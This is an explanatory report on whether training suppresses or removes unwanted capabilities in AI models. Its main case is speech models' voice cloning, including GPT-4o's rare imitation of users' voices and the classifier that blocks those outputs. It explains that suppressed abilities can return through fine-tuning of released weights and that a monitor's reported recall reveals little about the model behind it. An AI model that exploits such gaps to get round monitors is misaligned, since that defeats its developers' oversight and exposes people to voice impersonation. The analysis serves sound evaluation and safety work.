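# Suppressing versus removing latent capabilities in multimodal models

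## What it means to suppress or to remove a capability

A latent capability is something a machine-learning model can do with some input, some setting or a little further training, even if it does not do it in normal use. Models that learn from large amounts of text, images and recorded speech pick up many such capabilities that nobody asked for. In rare cases during testing, for example, OpenAI's GPT-4o, which takes in and produces speech, answered people in an imitation of their own voices. Developers who find a capability they do not want usually train the model further until the behaviour stops. The model may then have lost the ability, or it may still have it but show it too rarely for anyone to notice.

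Developers build these models in stages. In pre-training, the first and largest stage, they adjust the model's weights (the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output) until it predicts text, sound or images well across a huge, loosely sorted body of data. They don't specify which abilities the model should learn at this stage, and it tends to learn whatever helps prediction. Post-training, which covers all later training, teaches the model to follow instructions, decline some requests and keep to an approved voice. Much of it is fine-tuning, in which developers continue the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. They also use reinforcement learning, in which they score the model's outputs and train it towards higher scores.

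Old abilities may survive attempts to remove them. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) explains that knowledge in a language model does not sit in separate units that an engineer could delete. It is spread over many weights that also serve other purposes, so a change aimed at one fact can disturb unrelated ones. A developer who wants to keep the rest of the model working therefore has reason to change as little as possible.

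### Definitions an experimenter can apply

Let p be the rate at which a model shows the behaviour on a given distribution of inputs, for instance the fraction of conversations in which a voice assistant slips into the user's voice. Suppression lowers p on the deployment distribution, the inputs the model receives in normal use, but leaves whatever produces the behaviour in the model. After removal, p is low and the model is also no closer to the capability than a never-trained control, which is a comparable model that never had it. Restoring the capability would therefore take as much data and training as teaching it to the control from scratch.

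An experimenter can check this with a relearning test, which consists of briefly fine-tuning the unlearned model and watching how fast the capability returns. Giving the control the same fine-tuning yields a simple measure:

R = (training steps the control needs) ÷ (training steps the unlearned model needs)

Suppose someone fine-tunes both models on the same recordings, with the same settings, until each imitates voices as well as the original model did. The control needs 2,000 steps and the unlearned model needs 40. R is then 2,000/40, or 50, and the unlearned model evidently kept most of what the task requires. If it had also needed about 2,000 steps, R would be about 1, as expected if the capability had been removed.

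R is a matter of degree, and it depends on the target performance the experimenter chooses. A model may regain most of its former performance in a few training steps but take very long to regain the last few per cent, so it is best to fix more than one target beforehand and report R for each. If the control never reaches the target, R is undefined, and it is better to train both models for the same number of steps and compare their performance. An R well below 1 is more likely a sign that the procedure damaged the model than that the removal was especially thorough, because the model now learns the task worse than one that was never trained on it.

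Relearning time was used as a test before today's language models existed. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net* (Golatkar, Achille and Soatto, 2019) studied small image classifiers and raised the possibility that a network still holds information about a class and "just suppresses it in the output". Its crudest baseline deletes the part of the final layer that corresponds to the unwanted class. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the network then got every image of that class wrong, as did a network retrained without the class. Their error rates on the general test set were also nearly the same, 21.0% against 21.1%, although the deletion had left all the first network's earlier layers unchanged. The difference appeared in relearning time. The simple baselines quickly recovered perfect performance on the forgotten images, while a network that had never seen them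 took longer.

### Why a clean test record is weak evidence

Claims that a behaviour has gone often rest on the number of tests in which it did not appear. Suppose testers run n independent trials on inputs from the deployment distribution and never see the behaviour. If its true rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that probability to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/n, because ln 0.05 ≈ −3 and, when p is small, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p. Ten thousand trials without the behaviour are therefore compatible with about 300 occurrences per million conversations. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but the trials cannot show that. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take three million trials without the behaviour.

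Drug safety assessors use the same arithmetic. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a methods paper for medical reviewers, warns against reading "zero events detected" as proof that a treatment does not cause a suspected harm. It tells reviewers to ask how thorough the detection was, how many patients the trial followed, and for how long. Thorough detection is also important when testing AI models. If an automatic detector catches only half of all voice imitations, the bound doubles to 6/n, and the same 10,000 tests are compatible with 600 events in a million. The rule also applies within subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes for patients of different ages and sexes. If only 200 of the 10,000 tests used noisy recordings, the bound for noisy recordings is 3/200, or 1.5%.

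Test sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed language models answer billions a day, according to Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. A model could pass a thousand tests without a failure and still fail three million times in a billion queries, even if the test inputs matched those in use. Jones and colleagues distinguish this problem of scale from distribution shift, in which the inputs in use differ from the test inputs and may be more likely to trigger the behaviour.

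Part of the remedy is to sample many outputs from each query and record the fraction that show the behaviour, which Jones and colleagues call the query's elicitation probability. Many queries that look harmless have a small probability above zero. The highest probabilities grow predictably with the number of queries, so one can extrapolate from a small test to a larger deployment. In extrapolations from 900 queries to 90,000, their forecasts of misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. The method improves on reporting that the behaviour never appeared in testing, but it assumes that test and deployment inputs come from the same distribution.

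It also still measures p. Even if p is exactly zero on the deployment distribution, the capability could be suppressed rather than removed, because removal depends by definition on what happens outside that distribution.

### Four kinds of evidence

Testing with ordinary prompts gives the weakest evidence that a capability has been removed. If the behaviour appears and the detector is right, the model has the capability. A negative result only gives the 3/n bound on how often the behaviour occurs with such prompts.

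A stronger test changes the inputs or the settings, for example by rephrasing the question, switching language, adding noise to the audio or sampling outputs more randomly. If the behaviour returns, the earlier training had suppressed it only for inputs in the form used in that training. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey of unlearning for language models, describes models that had supposedly forgotten a set of facts. They answered the full questions wrongly, but an experimenter could still get the right answer by supplying only part of a question. If the behaviour does not return, that result applies only to the variations tried.

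Positive results of this kind can also mislead when the changed input itself contains the answer. Some researchers use an optimiser to search for an input, in the form of a string of numbers, that makes the model produce the target text. Ren and colleagues report that this technique can make a model output knowledge it never had, because an input with enough adjustable numbers works much like a small training run. Success then proves little about what the model had kept, so the experimenter has to try the same search on a control.

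Researchers can also examine a model's internal activations, the intermediate numbers it computes before giving an answer. One experiment that Ren and colleagues discuss compared the activations for questions the model was supposed to have forgotten, questions it was meant to retain, and questions it had never seen. All three groups came from the same synthetic source and had similar activations at first. After unlearning, the activations for the forgotten questions formed a cluster far from the other two groups. To separate those questions from the rest, the model must have retained some trace of the forgotten material.

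Such a result shows that a trace remains, but not that the model can turn the trace into the behaviour, since recognising a question is less than being able to answer it. If the researcher trains a separate classifier to read the activations, the classifier may also contribute to the result. Negative results are weaker still. Golatkar and colleagues treat every test as a readout, some function of the model's weights, and prove that if the distribution of the weights after forgetting matches that of a model which never saw the data, then every possible readout matches too. But one readout that finds nothing does not show that the others would also find nothing.

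Relearning tests can detect the most, because fine-tuning can use whatever the weights still contain, including structure that no prompt triggers and no researcher knows how to read. But fast recovery alone does not show that a capability was suppressed, because fine-tuning can also teach it from scratch. If the unlearned model recovers voice imitation in 40 steps and the never-trained control acquires it in 45 (again invented numbers), the task was easy to learn and the test has not revealed a hidden ability. Without the control, an experimenter would wrongly report this as recovery of a suppressed ability.

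Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, guard against this false positive by leaving the forgotten examples out of the fine-tuning data and by including a control. They made image classifiers unlearn a set of atypical aeroplane pictures, which lowered accuracy on those pictures to about 50%, and then fine-tuned the classifiers on only the remaining training images. Accuracy on the forgotten pictures rose to nearly 100% for many of the unlearning methods. The control, a classifier trained from scratch without those pictures, stayed at 50% after the same fine-tuning. The fine-tuning data could have taught both models equally, so the difference must come from what the unlearned classifiers had kept.

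A negative relearning result is the best evidence of removal available, but it applies only to the fine-tuning the experimenter tried. Different examples or a higher learning rate might bring the ability back. Some developers also train models to withstand fine-tuning, and slow relearning in those models may reflect that training as much as any loss of the ability. A ratio near 1 seems more trustworthy when it holds across several kinds of fine-tuning, including kinds the developer did not prepare for.

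### What "machine unlearning" promises

Much of the evidence on suppression and removal comes from research on machine unlearning, which began with the narrower problem of removing the influence of someone's data from a trained model after they withdraw it. The training data D is divided into the forget set F, which contains the withdrawn data, and the retain set R, which contains everything else (R here is a set of data, not the ratio above). Training involves chance, in the starting weights and the order of examples, so the same data can lead to many different models. Exact unlearning therefore requires that the updated model have the same probability distribution as a model trained on the retain set alone. The direct way to achieve this is to retrain from scratch without the forget set, which is usually far too expensive for a large model. Approximate unlearning requires only that the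 distance between the two distributions, by some chosen measure, stay below a set tolerance.

Under this definition, an unlearned network should behave like one retrained without the forget set, which may still classify much of that set correctly. When Golatkar and colleagues retrained networks without a hundred images of one class, the new networks misclassified only 15.3% of those images in a set of celebrity faces and 19.3% in CIFAR-10, because they had learned the class from its other images. A network that got all hundred wrong would be further from exact unlearning than one that got fifteen wrong, and it might reveal which images someone had asked to have removed.

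Research on language models now uses "unlearning" for nearly any attempt to make a model stop saying something. In *Position*, Yoon, Jun and No (2026) argue that "machine unlearning" should be kept for cases with a precisely specified forget set and a retrained model as the standard of success, and that other methods should go by other names, such as suppression, editing or alignment. They class training a model to reply "I don't know" as a refusal policy, and an output filter leaves the weights unchanged. They make the same complaint about benchmarks such as WMDP, a widely used test that scores a method by how badly the model afterwards answers questions on biological, chemical and cyber weapons. WMDP has no forget set or retrained reference, so a low score shows only that a capability has become less visible under those questions, and a model could get one by refusing every question.

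Yoon and colleagues accept that nobody can retrain a frontier model to check each claim, and suggest using smaller retraining studies or the last version of the model saved before the disputed data was added. But they object to redefining the goal just because it is hard to test. They grant that a deployment often only needs the model to withhold an answer, and they could accept "unlearning" as an umbrella term if authors qualified it consistently and tied each qualifier to its own kind of evidence. That concession makes the dispute over the word fairly minor. Their demand for a reference model, which would serve as a control, matters more.

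Even exact unlearning, though, deletes the influence of data, which is different from deleting an ability. Either can happen without the other. Yoon and colleagues imagine a developer who trained a model on another company's mathematical reasoning without permission and must now undo it. If the model merely stops answering the questions in that dataset, it may keep the general mathematical skill the dataset gave it. They call such a skill, which extends beyond the examples that taught it, a derived capability. Their definition requires removing it too, to the extent that a model retrained without the dataset would lack it.

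Voice imitation illustrates the opposite case, in which the data is removed but the capability remains. Suppose a developer retrains a speech model without any recordings of one woman, which is exact unlearning of her data. The new model has still learned from thousands of other speakers how to continue in a voice it hears, so it may well imitate her if given a short sample of her voice. When the retained data also teaches a capability, a retrained model is therefore the wrong control for testing whether that capability has been removed, and the control must instead be a model that lacks it.

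Such a control can be hard to define, which is partly why Siddiqui and colleagues chose image classifiers. To remove the knowledge needed for biological weapons from a language model but leave ordinary biology, researchers would have to decide where the forbidden part begins and find every training example that contributed to it. The model can also infer some of the missing knowledge from what it is allowed to keep. In such cases researchers use approximations, and R becomes less informative as the control becomes less comparable.

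### Methods that aim at removal

Ren and colleagues sort unlearning methods for language models by what their designers intend. Removal-intended methods are meant to take the knowledge out of the weights. Suppression-intended methods act on the input, the internal activations or the output to keep the knowledge from showing, though the model may still encode it. The main removal-intended method is gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training by changing the weights to make the forget set less probable. Developers usually also train normally on retained examples to limit the damage. LoRA fine-tuning counts as suppression even if its user hopes for removal, because it trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed.

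The survey classifies methods by their aims, but it concludes that those intended to remove a capability mostly suppress it. Gradient ascent does not reverse the steps by which the model learned. It rewards the model for making errors when the prompt contains material from the forget set, so the model can learn to detect that material and answer badly. This would explain the separate cluster of activations described above. Ren and colleagues also cite experiments in which fine-tuning on related or even independent facts restored the forgotten ones, and they know of no theory that guarantees removal in a large language model. Yoon and colleagues also group methods by intent, but they classify gradient ascent as suppression, describing it as a way to make chosen outputs less likely.

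Shankar and colleagues place a middle level between the two extremes, where the internal representation of the knowledge is weaker but partial recovery remains possible. A graded scale suits a ratio that can take any value between 1 and 50 better than a yes-or-no division does. Their top level, true forgetting, requires the model to be equivalent to one trained without the forget set, and none of the method families they reviewed reaches it.

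Whether that matters depends on who can access the weights. Shankar and colleagues regard suppression as an adequate defence for copyrighted text that ordinary users might extract through prompts. For hazardous knowledge they require true forgetting, since a determined adversary may have the model itself. Ren and colleagues likewise think suppression is enough for many commercial products, provided it holds under the expected conditions of use. A company that serves a model only through its own interface can monitor for the behaviour and block any outputs that suppression fails to prevent. Once it publishes the weights, anyone can fine-tune them, and R is then a rough measure of how much work the model's earlier training saves that person.

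## How speech models learn to imitate a voice from a few seconds of audio

During pre-training, speech models learn to continue speaking in a voice heard in the input, because the voice in the audio so far helps them predict the audio that follows. Some developers want this voice imitation for zero-shot text-to-speech, in which a product reads any text aloud in the voice of a short sample, even when the speaker does not appear in the training data. For others, such as OpenAI with GPT-4o, it is an unwanted side effect.

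### Turning sound into tokens

A digital recording is a long list of numbers. At 24,000 samples a second, three seconds of speech contain 72,000 numbers, far too many for a language model to predict easily one at a time. An audio codec shortens the list. Its encoder compresses the sound into frames, and a quantiser replaces each frame with the nearest entry in a fixed table, or codebook. A decoder can then rebuild the sound from these entries. The number of each entry is a token, which a language model can treat much like a word in a text.

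A single table would be too coarse, so codecs for speech models often use several in a row. The first table supplies the nearest entry, the second encodes the error left by the first, and so on. If a frame were a single number, say 7.3, the first table might supply 7 and the second would encode the remaining 0.3. *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) used the EnCodec codec, which cuts each second into 75 frames and describes each frame with eight tokens from tables of 1,024 entries. Three seconds of speech become 225 × 8 = 1,800 tokens. At 10 bits per token, the code takes 6,000 bits a second, compared with 384,000 for the raw 16-bit recording.

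These tokens have to preserve the voice, or the decoder could not rebuild the recording. Other ways of turning speech into tokens can lose most of it. Borsos, Marinier and colleagues (2022), in *AudioLM*, combined a codec's acoustic tokens with what they call semantic tokens, which come from the internal activations of a model trained to fill gaps in speech and mostly capture the words being said. To find out which tokens carry the voice, they trained a classifier to tell 291 speakers apart. It recognised every speaker after the codec had encoded and decoded the recordings. When AudioLM generated new audio from the semantic tokens alone, the classifier named the original speaker only 3.2% of the time, compared with 0.3% by chance.

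### Continuing the tokens continues the voice

Google trained AudioLM on 60,000 hours of English audiobooks from the Libri-Light collection, without transcripts. It contains three language models that run one after another. The first predicts semantic tokens, the second predicts the coarse acoustic tokens that go with them, and the third adds fine acoustic detail. Each is trained only to predict the next token from the tokens before it.

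These models learn to continue a voice without being explicitly taught what a speaker is, because doing so helps them predict the next acoustic token. If the first half of a training clip has a low, hoarse voice in an echoing room, the second half almost always has the same voice and room. A model that didn't use this pattern would spread its probability over many kinds of voice and predict the next token badly.

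For their main test, Borsos and colleagues gave AudioLM three seconds of speech from people outside its training data and had it generate seven more. The classifier recognised the original speaker in 92.6% of these continuations. Human listeners, asked whether the seven seconds were real or synthetic, were right 51.2% of the time, no better than guessing. A version trained on acoustic tokens alone also kept the speaker's voice and the recording conditions, but its speech was close to babble, so a model evidently doesn't need much competence in language to continue a voice.

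VALL-E, which Wang and colleagues built at Microsoft, added control over the words. It also learned from Libri-Light, which has about 7,000 speakers, with transcripts from a speech recogniser. One language model predicts the first token of each frame, and a second model fills in the other seven. If x is the text as a sequence of speech sounds and c₁, c₂, … are the first tokens of successive frames, the first model learns

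p(c₁, c₂, … | x) = ∏ₜ p(cₜ | c₁, …, cₜ₋₁, x)

In this formula, any earlier stretch of audio serves as a prompt for the rest, and no part of the recording is marked as a voice sample. To make VALL-E speak in a new voice, a user supplies a three-second recording with its transcript, followed by the new text. The model treats the recording as the start of a longer utterance and continues it in the same voice.

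If a model has only the text x, its average loss on the audio still to come, C, can be no lower than the entropy H(C | x). If it also has the earlier audio, P, the limit is H(C | x, P). The difference between these limits is how much the earlier audio can help, and it equals the information that P carries about C beyond what the text gives. Much of this information is about the voice, but some is about room acoustics and mood. VALL-E reproduced the echo and the emotion in its samples.

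Wang and colleagues measured speaker similarity, which later work also uses. A separate network turns each recording into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for recordings of the same person. The score is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, with a maximum of 1. VALL-E scored 0.580 for speakers who were not in its training data. Pairs of real recordings by the same person scored 0.754, and YourTTS, an older system that uses a separate speaker-embedding network, scored 0.337. VALL-E was less reliable at producing the right words, and a speech recogniser got 5.9% of them wrong, compared with 2.2% in real speech.

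They also withheld the voice sample from the first of the two models but still gave it to the second. Similarity fell from 0.585 to 0.236, while the word error rate stayed at 5.9%. The system therefore took the words from the text and most of the voice from the sample.

### Filling gaps in speech

A model can also learn to imitate a voice without using tokens or working from left to right. In *Voicebox*, Le, Vyas and colleagues (2023) trained a model at Meta to fill in missing speech, again on 60,000 hours of English audiobooks. They represented sound as a spectrogram, with 100 frames a second and 80 numbers per frame for the energy at different frequencies. In most training examples, they hid 70% to 100% of the clip. The model received any remaining audio and the full transcript, with each frame matched to its speech sound.

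Many different sounds could fill the gap correctly. Earlier models that assumed one right answer could typically fill only about a second. Voicebox instead uses flow matching, which learns to turn random noise into one plausible answer. Leaving out a very small constant, each training step goes as follows:

1. Take the real spectrogram x₁, random noise x₀ of the same size and a random number t between 0 and 1.
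2. Mix them into xₜ = (1 − t)x₀ + t x₁.
3. Have the network predict the direction from noise to speech, x₁ − x₀, given xₜ, t, the transcript and the audio that remains visible.
4. Adjust the weights to reduce the squared error of that prediction in the hidden frames.

To generate speech, the model starts from pure noise at t = 0 and follows its predicted direction in small steps until t = 1. For zero-shot text-to-speech, the developers leave a gap after the voice sample and give the model the sample's transcript followed by the new text.

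At that point the transcript determines the words and the noise is random, so the voice can come only from the surrounding audio. Voicebox needs no speaker labels because the rest of each clip already shows whose voice belongs in the gap. With three-second samples from unfamiliar speakers, Voicebox scored 0.681 for similarity, compared with 0.580 for VALL-E on the same measure, and had a word error rate of 1.9%.

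Later systems supply the same signal more directly. In *MimicLM*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to re-speak one recording in the voice and style of another. They used a collection with more than 620,000 English speakers, and both the reference recording and the recording the model had to produce came from the same person. The model has no component for extracting a speaker's features, because training on these pairs already teaches it what to carry over.

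### A skill, or a store of voices

Voice imitation seems to be mainly a general ability to infer a voice from context, even if the model builds what it infers out of features learned from its training speakers. AudioLM, VALL-E and Voicebox all imitated speakers who were not in their training data, which is evidence against imitation by storing voices. A model with 7,000 stored voices might still achieve some resemblance by choosing the closest or blending a few, but that explanation fits less well with VALL-E's copying of echo and emotion. It also fits poorly with a multilingual version of Voicebox, which could carry a voice from one language into another although Le and colleagues had not trained it on recordings in which one speaker mixed languages. Its average similarity across six languages was 0.481, against 0.335 for YourTTS.

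Imitating new voices also depends on the number of training speakers. *Transfer Learning from Speaker Verification to Multispeaker Text-To-Speech Synthesis* (2018) varied this number and found that zero-shot imitation required thousands. A model trained on few speakers can predict well by learning each voice separately, but with thousands it is simpler to learn a rule that works for any voice, including those outside the training data. In *ZMM-TTS* (2023), the network that computed voice embeddings had learned from more than 7,000 speakers, but the speech generator had learned from only a few hundred. In most languages, listeners still found its imitations of training speakers closer than those of new speakers.

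Other small systems also imitated speakers from their training set better than new ones. In *Content-Dependent Fine-Grained Speaker Embedding for Zero-Shot Speaker Adaptation in Text-to-Speech Synthesis* (2022), 15 listeners rated the new method's similarity to the real speakers at an average of 4.11 out of 5 for six speakers from the training set and 3.51 for eight speakers from outside it. *Zero-Shot Multi-Speaker Text-To-Speech with State-of-the-art Neural Speaker Embeddings* (2019) interpreted such a gap as a sign that the model was overfitting to its training speakers.

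Some of the difference may come from the choice of speakers, however. Wang and colleagues tested YourTTS and VALL-E on 108 speakers, then separately on the 11 who were not in YourTTS's training data. With ten-second samples, both models' similarity scores were lower for the 11, falling from 0.394 to 0.344 for YourTTS and from 0.484 to 0.414 for VALL-E. VALL-E had not been trained on any of the 108, so the 11 were probably just harder to imitate. But with three-second samples only YourTTS's score fell, and 11 speakers are too few to settle the matter.

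Accents provide better evidence that the training data matters. For audiobook readers, listeners rated the similarity of VALL-E's imitations at 4.38 out of 5, close to the 4.5 they gave real recordings. For speakers with varied accents, the ratings were 3.81 for VALL-E and 4.29 for real recordings. Wang and colleagues attributed the weaker result to the small number of accented speakers in Libri-Light. The skill is general, but it works best on voices like those in the training data. The model may also imitate a particular speaker somewhat better if that speaker was in the training data, and exact unlearning would remove that advantage.

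### Voice cloning in 2026

*VALL-E 2* (2024) reports that a successor to VALL-E reached human parity on two standard sets of recordings. Developers have since enlarged the training data and extended voice cloning to more languages. Hu, Zhu and colleagues trained the models in *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (2026) on more than 5 million hours of speech in ten languages, over 80 times as much as VALL-E had. The models clone a voice from three seconds of audio, and the best version scored higher on speaker similarity in all ten languages than the commercial systems MiniMax and ElevenLabs. In English it scored 0.829, compared with 0.756 for MiniMax and 0.613 for ElevenLabs. On the English part of another test set, Seed-TTS, a speech recogniser had a word error rate of 1.24% when transcribing one version's speech, lower than its 2.14% on real recordings.

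Mistral's Voxtral TTS combines the two routes. A language model predicts semantic tokens one after another, and flow matching generates the acoustic tokens for each frame. *Voxtral TTS* (Liu, Tacnet and colleagues, 2026) reports a similarity of 0.628 on the Seed-TTS set, against 0.392 and 0.413 for two ElevenLabs models. In a blind comparison of cloned voices in nine languages, listeners preferred Mistral's model to ElevenLabs Flash v2.5 in 68.4% of cases. This figure reflects their combined judgment of likeness, naturalness and expressiveness.

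Liu and colleagues also compared the model before and after post-training, which used pairs of better and worse outputs, with speaker similarity among the criteria for choosing the better one. Intelligibility improved in most languages, but speaker similarity changed by no more than 0.01. The model had therefore gained practically all of its ability to imitate voices during pre-training.

The scores from these two reports do not form a ranking, because an embedding model that separates speakers differently gives different numbers. Xiang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS*, show how much this matters by scoring the same systems with two embedding models, WavLM and ERes2Net. These are the results on the English part of the Seed-TTS set:

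| Speech | WavLM | ERes2Net |
|---|---|---|
| LongCat-AudioDiT-3.5B | 0.786 | 0.771 |
| Dots.TTS-2B | 0.771 | 0.792 |
| Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS | 0.762 | 0.815 |
| VoxCPM2 | 0.753 | 0.725 |
| Real recordings | 0.734 | 0.742 |
| CosyVoice3-1.5B | 0.720 | 0.789 |
| F5-TTS | 0.647 | 0.742 |

VoxCPM2 scores above real recordings on one similarity measure and below them on the other, and CosyVoice3 does the reverse. Three systems beat real recordings on both. A model can copy the mood, microphone and background of its sample, whereas two real recordings of the same person differ in these, so a higher score cannot mean that the model sounds more like the person than the person does. Xiang and colleagues also rewarded their model during reinforcement learning for a high speaker-verification score, which is the same kind of measure. The table does support the conclusion that several current systems imitate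 strangers so closely that automatic similarity scores are no longer informative at the top of the range.

Imitation has also become less dependent on clean samples. VALL-E copied the echo of a room along with the voice, but Xiang and colleagues trained part of their system to produce clean speech from degraded samples while keeping the speaker's timbre. Given samples with heavy echo, the system scored 0.741 on similarity, compared with 0.415 for ElevenLabs v3.

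### Cloned, preset and fine-tuned voices

Imitation from context is easy to confuse with two other abilities. A model may offer preset voices, which the developer has chosen and the user selects by name. Someone may also fine-tune the model on recordings of one speaker to teach it a new voice, which changes its weights. In imitation from context, the weights stay fixed and the model copies the voice from a recording in its input, so each request can use a different voice.

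A preset voice can depend on either mechanism. In tests of Voxtral's preset voices, Liu and colleagues changed the emotion by giving the model a different sample from the same speaker. These presets are samples that the developer supplies, and the model imitates them as it would any other speaker's. If the developer removed the model's ability to imitate, the presets would stop working. Mistral could publish the weights without the encoder that processes new samples and still offer the presets, because it could supply the preset samples already encoded.

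In the CustomVoice versions of Qwen3-TTS, by contrast, fine-tuning stores the chosen voices in the weights. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned their base model on recordings of a speaker called Aiden in one language, and the resulting model spoke in all ten languages. Xiang and colleagues use a longer procedure. They first fine-tune the whole system on recordings of the new speaker mixed with an equal duration of older training data, so that it keeps its other abilities, and then adjust only the part that renders the sound. Both teams evaluated the fine-tuned voices by word error rate, which measures how clearly the model speaks but not how closely it resembles the speaker.

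Product descriptions are therefore a poor guide to what a model can do. The overview of the Qwen3-TTS family lists voice cloning as a feature of the base models but not of CustomVoice. Yet CustomVoice comes from the base model through what Hu and colleagues call lightweight fine-tuning, so it may well still be able to imitate voices. The opposite mistake is to conclude that a model could imitate all along because it reproduces one person's voice after being fine-tuned on that person's recordings. Learning one voice does not demonstrate the general skill, so an experimenter has to test both the fine-tuned model and the never-trained control on other people's voices, without further training.

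## GPT-4o and the imitation of users' voices

GPT-4o handles text, images and sound in a single neural network, so a recording of the user's voice is part of the input from which it generates a spoken reply. OpenAI disclosed in its *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), a report on the model's risks and safety tests, that the model had on rare occasions answered in a voice like the user's. OpenAI published one recording, in which the model is speaking to a red teamer, a person asked to look for failures, when it shouts "No!" and continues the sentence in a voice similar to the tester's.

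More than 100 outside red teamers, who together spoke 45 languages, tested GPT-4o from March to June 2024. They started with early development versions and finished with the iPhone app. OpenAI did not disclose how many conversations they held, how many imitations they heard or which version produced the clip. The only measure of frequency in the system card is the word "rare", which could mean one conversation in a thousand or one in a million.

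### Keeping the model to its own voices

OpenAI took one measure outside the model and one inside it, which was post-training. It put a voice sample in GPT-4o's system message, a part of the input that comes from the developer rather than the user. In all the post-training audio, the correct reply used the sample's voice. These voices came from a small preset group that OpenAI had created with voice actors. OpenAI also used diverse speakers for the users' side of post-training so that the model would work equally well for everyone, but this variety probably also trained the model to keep its own voice independent of the user's.

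The outside measure is a classifier, a separate program that checks the audio while GPT-4o is generating it. If the voice does not match the chosen preset, the classifier blocks the output and the conversation ends. OpenAI tested the classifier on samples of other preset voices, on clips in which GPT-4o had used a voice from its prompt, and on various human recordings. It caught every "meaningful" deviation in these tests.

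OpenAI reports that the classifier's recall, the share of real deviations it catches, was 1.0 both in English and in a sample of roughly the 20 most widely spoken languages. Its precision, the share of its alarms that are justified, was 0.96 in English and 0.95 in the other languages. Lower precision means that the classifier cuts off more innocent conversations, which is how OpenAI itself describes the problem. The German news site heise online, in *ChatGPT imitated the user's voice during internal OpenAI tests*, took it to mean a higher risk of imitation outside English, but the recall is the same.

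### What the classifier's figures measure

These figures describe the product as a whole and reveal almost nothing about the model inside it. Let p be the rate at which GPT-4o departs from its preset voice, and m the share of departures that the classifier misses. Users then hear an unapproved voice at a rate of

p × m

If recall is exactly 1, m is zero and so is the product, whether the model imitates a user's voice in one conversation out of ten or one out of ten million. OpenAI could have reported the same recall without any post-training.

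It is also hard to know how close m is to zero, because OpenAI did not publish the number of deviations in its test. By the 3/n rule, a classifier that caught all 300 deviations in a test could still miss up to 1% of deviations in general. The result also depends on what counts as a meaningful deviation, and the card gives no threshold. The test clips may have been cleaner than real calls. OpenAI built many of its audio tests by converting text to speech, and it acknowledges that such inputs may not capture background noise or several people talking at once.

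Precision is even harder to interpret, because it depends on how common deviations are in the test. If 500 of 1,000 test conversations contained a deviation and the classifier caught them all, a precision of 0.96 would mean that it also stopped about 21 of the 500 normal conversations, or roughly 4%. In a million real conversations, of which 1,000 contained a deviation, the same classifier would stop those 1,000 and about 42,000 normal ones, for a precision of around 2%. OpenAI is unlikely to have launched a product that wrongly stopped 4% of normal conversations, so the real test was probably different from this hypothetical one. But nobody outside the company can tell how often the classifier interrupts people by mistake without knowing the mix of clips in the test.

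The card does not estimate p, but OpenAI could do so quite easily by multiplying the share of real conversations that the classifier stops by its precision in real use, then dividing by its recall. If the classifier stopped 50 conversations in a million and 40 of those stops were justified, then with perfect recall p would be 40 in a million. This would count every departure from the preset voice, so someone would still have to listen to the stopped conversations to find the ones in which the model imitated its user.

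### Choosing which voice to copy

Post-training probably lowered p, but OpenAI's method gives little reason to think that it removed the ability. The company defines voice generation as creating human-sounding synthetic speech, including from a short clip, and says it used "that ability" to produce the voices of Advanced Voice Mode, ChatGPT's spoken interface. The preset voices and the unwanted imitations therefore seem to come from the same ability.

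A simplified account of the training assumes that the model has one general skill, copying a voice from its input, and a learned preference for which voice to copy. The input contains two voices, s in the system message and u from the user. The model copies s with probability 1 − ε and u with probability ε. Each post-training example rewards a reply in the voice of s, so ε falls. But each example also rewards skilful copying, because a reply that only vaguely resembled s would match the correct answer less closely. This training can push ε very close to zero while maintaining or even improving the skill that lets the model imitate u.

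GPT-4o might instead have stored its few preset voices in its weights and used the sample only as a label for which one to produce. The general skill of copying a voice could then fade because post-training never requires it. One could test this by putting an unfamiliar voice in the system message. A model that copies would follow the new sample, while one that had only stored its presets would use one of them or produce a poor imitation.

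OpenAI has not published that experiment, but its description of the risk fits copying better. In its example of misuse, a user uploads a clip of someone and asks GPT-4o for a speech in that person's voice, which could happen "if we allowed" it. The company evidently treated this as something the model could still do but should not be allowed to. OpenAI also concedes that unintentional voice generation "still exists as a weakness of the model" and relies on the classifier to end the conversation when it happens.

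Simon Willison, a software developer outside OpenAI, drew a similar conclusion. In *GPT-4o System Card*, a blog post about OpenAI's document, Willison (2024) inferred from the card, rather than from testing, that the underlying model can produce almost any voice imaginable and that OpenAI had restricted this ability. He also calls the imitation of users a "now fixed" bug. That is a fair description of the product if the classifier works as reported, but OpenAI's own admission rules it out as a description of the model.

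In this report's terms, this is suppression with a filter added. OpenAI never claimed to have removed the model's ability to copy voices, and it could not have removed it entirely without finding another way to produce the preset voices. A relearning test would add little, because the model already uses this ability in normal operation. It would be more useful to measure the rate p with the classifier switched off, separately for ordinary speech and for the inputs most likely to cause problems.

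### Refusing to identify a speaker

The same card covers recognising who is speaking, a second ability that OpenAI did not want people to use. Here the company trained the model to refuse. If a user plays a recording of a celebrity saying a random sentence and asks who it is, GPT-4o should decline. If someone recites "four score and seven years ago", it may name Abraham Lincoln, because the answer comes from the words, not the voice. It may also answer when the recording explicitly identifies the speaker.

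OpenAI compared an early version with the one it deployed:

| Type of request | Early version | Deployed version |
|---|---|---|
| Should refuse | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| Should answer | 0.70 | 0.83 |

Both scores are the share of cases in which the model responded correctly. The model became more reliable at refusing and also better at answering harmless requests, so the training did not just teach it to refuse every request that mentions a speaker.

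However, the refusal score measures only the model's willingness to identify speakers. A model that named a random person every time would score as badly as one that named every speaker correctly. The score could therefore have risen from 0.83 to 0.98 whether the ability was completely removed, stayed the same, or never existed. OpenAI does not report whether the early version named the right people when it failed to refuse, which would at least have shown whether it had the ability in the first place.

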